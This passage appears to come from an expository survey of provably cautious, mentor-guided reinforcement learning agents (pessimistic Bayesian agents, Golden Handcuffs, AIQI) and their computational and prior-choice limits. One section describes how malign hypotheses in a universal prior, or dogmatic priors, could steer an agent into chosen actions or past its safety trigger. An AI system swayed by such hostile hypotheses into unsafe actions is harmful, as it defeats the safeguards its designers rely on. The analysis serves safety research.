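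For planning, the algorithm looks $k$ steps ahead, where $k$ is the smallest number with $\gamma^k \le \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 44 steps. If there are 100 possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, the number of possible futures is

$$100^{44} = 10^{88},$$

and the algorithm needs a forecast for each of them from every plausible world-model. A machine that handled a billion billion futures per second would take $10^{70}$ seconds to choose one action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent must look 459 steps ahead, over $10^{918}$ futures.

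As shortcuts, the algorithm ignores everything beyond step $k$ and takes a new minimum over world-models at every step. Neither shortcut harms the central safety argument. If the plausible set contains $\mu_E$, the copy of the true world in which reward stops once $E$ happens, an action that makes $E$ happen still scores 0, because the minimum at each later step can be no higher than $\mu_E$'s prediction of 0. The algorithm also hands over to the mentor when the best available score is 0. The guarantee of matching the mentor is less secure, because its proof compares the values of whole policies, each within a single world-model.

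### Why some doubts fade so slowly

Restricting the hypotheses makes each forecast computable, but the agent still gains confidence only slowly that a disaster will *never* happen. This slowness, which Ebtekar and Cohen had to work around, follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

Suppose the true world is deterministic and always gives a reward. For every program $q$, the agent has a world-model that runs $q$ in the background, one step of $q$ for each step of the world. This world-model matches the true world until $q$ halts, then predicts zero reward forever. While $q$ is running, the world-model's posterior weight cannot fall below its prior weight, because it has predicted everything correctly.

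Now suppose that some computable function $g(t)$ shrinks to zero and always exceeds the agent's remaining doubt, which is its probability at step $t$ that reward will ever stop. Then we could use $g$ to find out whether $q$ halts. We would find a step $t$ at which $g(t)$ is below the prior weight of $q$'s world-model, then run $q$ for $t$ steps. If $q$ had not halted by then, it never would, because a later halt would mean that the agent's doubt at step $t$ exceeded $g(t)$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every $q$, so no such $g$ exists.

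These world-models need only one extra computation per time step, so a class with time limits also contains them, as long as its memory limit grows with time. The argument does not apply to forecasts about the near future, because the agent can soon check them. For forecasts 460 steps ahead and a true world with prior weight $2^{-100}$, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound limits the expected sum of the mistaken probabilities to about 32,000.

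### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In universal artificial intelligence, the language is determined by a *reference machine*, a universal computer that the designers choose. Any such machine can simulate any other by first reading a translation program. If the translation program is 100 bits long, a hypothesis becomes at most 100 bits longer in the new language.

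The choice of language hardly matters for prediction. The number of wrong predictions about a deterministic computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the length of its shortest program, so a worse language adds perhaps a few hundred mistakes over an unlimited lifetime. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on bad universal priors, stress that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They note that attempts to identify a natural reference machine have not succeeded.

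In the safety bounds, extra bits of program length have a multiplicative effect instead of an additive one. In the bound for the 2020 agent, the product of $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the copy $\mu_E$. If the copy is 100 bits longer on another machine, $1-\beta$ must be $10^{30}$ times smaller for the same protection. The Golden Handcuffs agent's reward range $L$ may have to be $10^{30}$ times larger. Part of its performance bound includes a waiting time that grows like $L^6$, so that wait would become about $10^{180}$ times longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the constant $C$ in their safety bound exists, but they don't give its value.

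Designers could try to exploit this by choosing a machine on which disasters have short descriptions. To build a specific disaster into the machine's language, they would have to define it, which these agents are supposed to make unnecessary. But they might still build in general concepts, such as people and damage, so that many related disasters would take fewer bits to describe.

### A prior that freezes the agent

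Leike and Hutter show how badly the choice can go wrong. They take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and construct a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to it. They call this a *dogmatic prior*. Most of its weight is on a world-model $\nu$ that copies the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after any departure. The new mixture is

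$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ keeps about 91 percent of the weight. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in the rest, so its value is at most 0.091. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value of more than 0.1 from doing so.

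It follows that the right prior can bring AIXI's initial value within any chosen distance of any computable policy's, in every environment. AIXI's claim to the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence score also depends on using the same machine to define the agent and the score. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. A different prior in the same paper makes all actions look equally good for a lifetime of $m$ steps. This prior is easier to dismiss, since its machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and the construction fails if the lifetime grows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that keeps AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

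The world-model $\nu$ closely resembles the copy $\mu_E$ and the wrapper program in the Golden Handcuffs proof. All three match experience so far and predict ruin after some untried action. Leike and Hutter present the effect of such models as a malfunction, but the cautious agents use it deliberately, which they can do because they have a mentor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a cure for dogmatic priors, but an agent that explores for itself may take a fatal action.

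Suppose the 2020 agent starts with weights like those above. It draws a world-model at random when it decides whether to ask, so about 9 percent of its draws come from the undogmatic part, and some of these lead to queries. If the mentor then departs from $\pi$ and receives any reward, the prediction of $\nu$ was false and $\nu$ loses all its weight. The theorem that the agent eventually matches its mentor holds for every prior that gives positive weight to the true world and the true mentor policy. A dogma can survive only if the mentor never breaks it, or if breaking it would not have helped.

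A bad prior does more damage to safety when it gives the zero-reward copies too little weight than when it gives them too much. Their weight could be so small that a pessimism level of 0.999999 would exclude nearly all of them. The mentor can't correct this, because ordinary experience contains no evidence about acts that nobody has tried.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Christiano has argued that the universal prior might be malign as well as arbitrary, because hypotheses containing simulated beings like those Dai described in the discussion of BoMAI might outweigh the honest hypothesis. These beings could try to sway any agent with such a prior by writing their predictions at some easily described place in their world.

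An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and which of its many streams of data reaches the agent. Suppose there are $2^{60}$ streams, so specifying one takes 60 bits. The simulated beings care only about the streams that feed important decisions. If there are $2^{20}$ of these, dividing their attention among them adds the equivalent of 20 bits to the treacherous program. That gives it an advantage of 40 bits, or about a trillion to one, before counting the bits needed to describe the beings' universe and the place where they write. Nobody knows how to estimate these numbers confidently, and Cohen's reply that a treacherous program probably needs more bits than an honest one is still disputed.

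The 2020 agent is partly protected from hostile world-models. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any world-model in its plausible set gives it, so as long as the true world is in that set, no hostile world-model can make a policy look better than it is. But a hostile world-model can make policies look worse by predicting zero reward for every action except one. The agent will then take that action if the other world-models give it a positive value, unless it would break a precedent that $\beta$ is high enough to protect. In that case every action scores 0 and the agent asks its mentor.

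Hostile hypotheses also weaken the guarantee by taking up weight. If they predict ordinary events as well as the true hypothesis does and outweigh it by a trillion to one, no amount of mentoring could raise the true hypothesis's weight above one in a trillion. The designers would have to allow for that when they set $\beta$.

The Golden Handcuffs agent averages over world-models, so a hostile one has influence in proportion to its weight, and the enlarged reward range multiplies this influence. Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and a hostile world-model with 1 percent of the weight predicts a reward of −1,000 forever unless the agent takes one particular action. The other actions, normally worth 0.6, then have a value of about −9.4, while the favored action still has a value of 0.6. The safety trigger stays off and the agent takes the favored action. With AIXI's usual rewards between 0 and 1, the same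 world-model could lower the other values by only 0.006. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem still applies, so the favored action cannot be a first occurrence that is simple enough for $L$ to cover. A mentor rollout would also refute the hostile forecast immediately if the mentor took one of the other actions, but the hostile world-model may need to succeed only once.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

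The proof that the universal mixture is incomputable also shows that every computable predictor fails in some computable world. That world can contradict the predictor's forecasts at every step just by running the predictor. This could happen in practice wherever somebody has a copy of the agent's code and a faster computer.

An agent that compares a million world-models does far more computation than any one of them, so none of them does enough to simulate another agent of the same kind. If two such agents meet, neither has a correct hypothesis about the world it is in. The same applies to a single agent whose own computer is part of the world, if its calculations affect what it later observes, for instance through the heat they produce. The problem remains even with unlimited computing power, because AIXI's world-models are semicomputable and AIXI isn't, so a world that contains a second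 AIXI need not be among the first one's hypotheses. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that keep its answers consistent. An agent that plans using the oracle can then be among its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Leike, Wyeth and others developed this approach between 2015 and 2025. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an anytime algorithm can approach these agents too, though again without indicating how close it is. The safety proof for the 2020 agent should largely carry over, because a program that can simulate the world with the oracle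 can also check for $E$ and stop the reward. Using a reflective oracle would restore prior support in worlds with several such agents, but it would not increase $w(\mu)$.

Ebtekar and Cohen mention another way to admit ignorance, drawing on 2025 work by Wyeth and Hutter. When the probabilities in a world-model sum to less than 1, designers can treat the missing probability as the absence of a prediction rather than as the chance that the world ends. If they assign the worst possible reward to this gap, the agent becomes pessimistic wherever its hypotheses are incomplete. Suppose a world-model predicts a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.99 and leaves 0.01 open. The value is 0.99 if the gap counts as 0, but about −9 if it counts as $-1{,}000$, which is low enough for the agent to call the mentor. This method does not cover cases where all the hypotheses make confident but wrong predictions.

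In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy has helped develop, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A hypothesis can therefore be correct even if it describes the true world only partially. Cohen and Hutter use a similar max-min rule, but their theorems assume that one of the agent's world-models is exactly right.

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument requires less than this, however. They remark that it works for any class of world-models that contains a zero-reward copy of each member for every event of concern. The proof uses the true world only to ensure that some world-model keeps enough weight for its copies to stay in the plausible set. A small class can ensure this without containing the true world.

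Suppose designers have 100 world-models, all slightly wrong, and 1,000 programs that each detect one kind of event. They add a copy of every world-model for every detector, making 100,100 hypotheses, and weight them equally. A copy keeps the same weight as its original until its event happens. The best original and its surviving copies together always hold at least 1 percent of the weight, so each holds at least 1/100,100. With $\beta = 0.999999$, they are all in the plausible set. If the world-models never rule out what actually happens, the agent will not be the first to cause any of the 1,000 events, whatever the true world is like.

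But designers who had 1,000 working detectors could forbid the agent to trigger any of them. The 2020 theorem can protect against disasters nobody has described because its class is very large, but that size also makes the agent intractable.

### An agent that predicts returns

AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), predicts its own future reward without using a world-model. For each action, it forecasts the discounted total reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded to one of $M$ levels. It usually takes the action with the highest average forecast, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

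The agent knows the total for a given step only $H$ steps later, so AIQI keeps at least $H$ separate versions of its record. Each version adds the observed total at regular intervals that are long enough for the previous total to be known. A Bayesian mixture predicts the next entry. With 10 actions, the agent makes 10 forecasts per step instead of searching $10^{88}$ futures, although those forecasts are incomputable over a universal class.

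Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the long run. They describe it as the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments. The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own returns. That distribution depends on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition. They also tested a computable approximation of AIQI.

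AIQI is not a cautious agent, and it eventually dies in a world where some sequence of three actions is fatal. With $\tau = 0.01$ and 10 actions, it takes any given action at random with probability 0.001, so it takes any particular sequence of three actions by chance about once in a billion steps.

Its design suggests a form of pessimism that needs less computation. A class of return-predictors can contain some that match the true predictor until $E$ happens and predict zero afterwards. An agent that used the lowest plausible forecast for each action, and a mentor instead of random exploration, would have the same reason to avoid $E$ as the 2020 agent, without searching through possible futures. Proving this would take new work, because changing how the agent acts also changes the returns it must predict.

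### Steps towards working versions

Cohen called the 2020 agent "definitely not tractable" in his and Hutter's online announcement of it. The announcement predicts that the most powerful approximations will replace Bayesian reasoning and exhaustive planning with whatever AI methods are then state of the art. Cohen acknowledged that this replacement might ruin the safety results.

Cohen's 2023 Oxford thesis addresses one component, the measurement of uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function, with an error bar on each prediction. The error bars widen for inputs unlike those in the data, according to a measure of similarity called the kernel. For $n$ data points, the standard method takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$. Cohen developed a kernel that needs time proportional to $n \log n$ and memory proportional to $n$.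 Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 data points then require a few million operations instead of about $10^{15}$. On regression benchmarks, the new kernel significantly outperformed the usual fast approximations, which summarize the data with a smaller set of points.

This is a tool for building a pessimistic agent, not an agent itself, and its notion of novelty is narrower than the one in the theorems. A Gaussian process gives high uncertainty to inputs unlike those it was trained on, but not necessarily to an action that resembles earlier ones and would still be the first of its kind by some simple rule.

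*Learning to be cautious* (2025) includes a task that shows why a neural version of a pessimistic agent needs at least one network that predicts a low reward for guessing on unfamiliar inputs. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct, and the eleventh always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees a boot or a letter. Suppose that three neural networks estimate the reward for answering "5" to the boot as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.37, so an agent that averages will guess, while one that uses the minimum will take the safe 0.25. But if the networks all make a similar mistake and estimate 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the minimum is 0.7 and the pessimistic agent guesses too. Three networks trained on the same digits may not include one that predicts no reward for naming a digit when shown a boot, although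 a universal class always contains such a hypothesis.

The adversary proposed in *Safety cases for Pessimism* would search for a bad world-model, so the design does not rely on several networks to disagree. A limit on how badly that world-model may fit the data replaces $\beta$, and it matters whether designers set this limit as a total or as an average per step. If the loss is the usual logarithmic one, a total leeway of 20 nats admits world-models that the data make up to about 500 million times less likely than the best one. An average leeway of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1,000 nats over a million steps, which admits world-models up to about $10^{434}$ times less likely. With a fixed average, more data would make the agent more timid, because the total leeway would grow and the adversary could use all of it on a few important steps.

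### Whether neural networks inherit the guarantees

Citing work by Buzaglo, Lotfi, Mingard and their colleagues, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction on which the universal mixture is based. If that is right, they write, it may be feasible to adapt existing machine learning techniques to build Golden Handcuffs. They add that Xu and colleagues (2025) have already trained pessimism into neural networks in a different context.

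Networks' bias towards simple explanations is good evidence that they often assign high probability to the same outcomes as the universal mixture. But the safety theorems require the mixture to assign at least a small, known probability to ruin after every simple unprecedented event. A predictor could match the mixture almost perfectly on ordinary data and lack this property, because the training loss scores only predictions about things that happened and so contains no information about what the network would predict after an event $E$ that has never happened.

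The Golden Handcuffs agent's real rewards are never negative, so a network that learns from them will go a million steps or more without a single reward of $-L$. A learner that only counted would estimate the chance of such a reward at about one in a million, in familiar and novel situations alike. The safety trigger would then never hold if $L$ were small, and would always hold if $L$ were large enough. In the universal mixture, by contrast, the probability of ruin falls during routine and jumps whenever a short program can pick out the present moment. A network would have to reproduce those jumps without any examples of them in its training data.

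Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral offers some support for the comparison, but silence is a simple pattern in the text itself. To respond cautiously to an unprecedented event, a network must also represent the event and become less certain because it is new.

Suwandi's result about rare histories limits how much average accuracy can help. Designers could stage unfamiliar events and check whether the network's probability of $-L$ rises enough to call the mentor. This test would cover only the events the designers thought of, whereas the theorem for the ideal agent covers every event below a given complexity.
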